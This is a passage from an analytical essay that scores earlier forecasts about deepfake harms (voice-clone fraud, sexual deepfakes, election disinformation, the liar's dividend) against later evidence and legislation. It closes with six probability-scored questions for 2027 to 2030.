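| Cloned voices trick people out of money | Yes | 85% |
| Fakes put invented words in politicians' mouths | Yes | 85% |
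| Guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fake | Yes | 20% |
| Hoaxes convince the public by 2022 that nothing is real | No | 20% |
| Deepfakes throw American politics into disorder in 2020 | No | 20% |
| Late fakes sway the American election of 2024 | No measured effect | 20% |

The panic rule scores 0.47 on this list and the persistence rule 0.35. Both lose to the constant 50%, with its 0.25, while the mixed rule scores 0.12:

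[3 × 0.0225 + 1 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.04] / 7 = 0.8275 / 7 ≈ 0.12

The rule's one error shows that its question about a victim is vague. The rule gave the dismissal of a genuine recording only 20% because this seems to harm the public in general. But if the Japanese finance official in Rini's example had called the reporter's recording a fake, he would have gained and the reporter would have been a particular victim. On that reading, the forecast is 85% and the score falls to 0.03.

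The test was not blind, because anyone who proposes a rule about identifiable victims in 2026 already knows that sexual deepfakes and voice fraud grew while the feared election disasters did not happen. This simple rule fits both the old cases and the new ones, which neither account does alone, but only forecasts of future events can show whether it predicts anything.

### How the eight forecasts fared

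The panic account's forecast about mass effects has been the most accurate of its four. No one has shown that synthetic media decided an election, although no one has measured the effect of AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms, and Rini's forecast about trust in recordings extends to 2030.

The forecast that alarm would exceed measured harm held for elections and failed for sexual deepfakes. For fraud nobody has the figures to judge.

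Supporters of the panic account also expected alarm to fall regardless of the evidence. Election coverage did fall, but only after the feared effects had failed to appear, so its support for their view is ambiguous. Lawmakers' interest in sexual deepfakes rose in 2026 along with the number of pictures, which looks more like a response to evidence.

Their forecast that laws would be too broad and miss the real injury is half right. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts is broad, and the American removal duty does little about the tools. The EU's legislators were more careful. Cuatrecasas notes that altering a picture does not count as manipulation under the ban if it exposes no more of the person's intimate parts. But the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) also requires consent to be specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, which will probably make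 companies even less willing to accept lawful requests.

The persistent-harm account has the better record, though on a narrower subject. Sexual abuse did recur with the new technology, but this was easy to forecast because it was already happening in 2017. The forecast that the victims would come from the same groups held for women and girls, but there are no comparable counts for the other groups on Citron's list. The volume of abuse material rose as the cost of making it fell, although the Internet Watch Foundation recorded a dip in AI-made still images of child abuse in 2025.

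The fourth forecast, that remedies would come late and cover only part of the harm, held in some places. Virginia met a deadline of two to three years, but Congress missed it by more than four years. American victims still have no federal right to sue. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes. The title of TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) indicates that the victims were famous, which is consistent with McGlynn's complaint that authorities respond faster to famous victims.

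### Six questions for 2027 to 2030

The following questions have deadlines and public answers, so anyone can score the probabilities later.

1. Will the Internet Watch Foundation count more than 20,000 AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse for 2027, in figures published by the end of 2028? 75%. A yes would support the persistent-harm forecast of rising volume. The images counted in the first half of 2026 imply about 12,600 for that year, and the total would be about 16,000 even if videos stayed at their 2025 level. New laws could slow the growth, and analysts may look elsewhere or fail to recognise the best fakes.

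2. Will the share of English-language news stories that mention AI, elections and threat together be lower in October and November 2028 than in the same months of 2024? 40%. This tests the panic account's claim that alarm fades, using the method of Simon and Altay's count. The share was already falling in 2025. But campaigns spent far more on AI-made ads in 2026 than in 2024, which gives reporters more to write about.

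3. Will a court or electoral authority annul or overturn a national election by the end of 2030 and name synthetic media as a main reason? 3%. A yes would refute the panic account's strongest forecast. The probability is low because proving that a fake changed enough votes is very difficult, and most evidence suggests that persuasion has small effects. It is above zero because there will be many elections in that time, and some courts may act on less proof. A no would be weaker evidence, since a fake could sway a close election without anyone being able to prove it.

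4. Will an American or British government body publish an official total for a single year, by the end of 2029, that puts losses to fraud using cloned voices or fake video at over $1 billion? 35%. The mixed rule strongly favours growth in this kind of fraud, and single cases have already reached tens of millions. The low figure reflects the poor state of official fraud statistics, so a no would say little about the harm itself.

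5. Will a regulator fine a company under the EU's nudification ban by the end of 2028? 40%. A yes over pictures of real, unconsenting people would count against both accounts, since it would mean that a law drafted after an outcry had reached the right offender within a few years. The European Parliament's *AI Act* says that the ban applies to people who use such systems for this purpose as well as to suppliers, and Grok's conduct in 2025 gives regulators an obvious kind of case to look for. But suppliers with "adequate" safeguards are exempt, companies will dispute what that means, and anonymous operators are hard to find.

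6. If researchers repeat the experiments on the liar's dividend with video and current tools, and publish by the end of 2030, will a politician's false claim that a genuine video is fake win back a statistically significant amount of support? 40%, conditional on a repeat with at least 1,000 participants. The claim largely failed against video in the original experiments, but far more viewers have since seen a convincing fake. On the other hand, people may go on judging a video by who published it. A yes would support Rini's fear about recordings and count against the panic account's expectation that viewers adapt.
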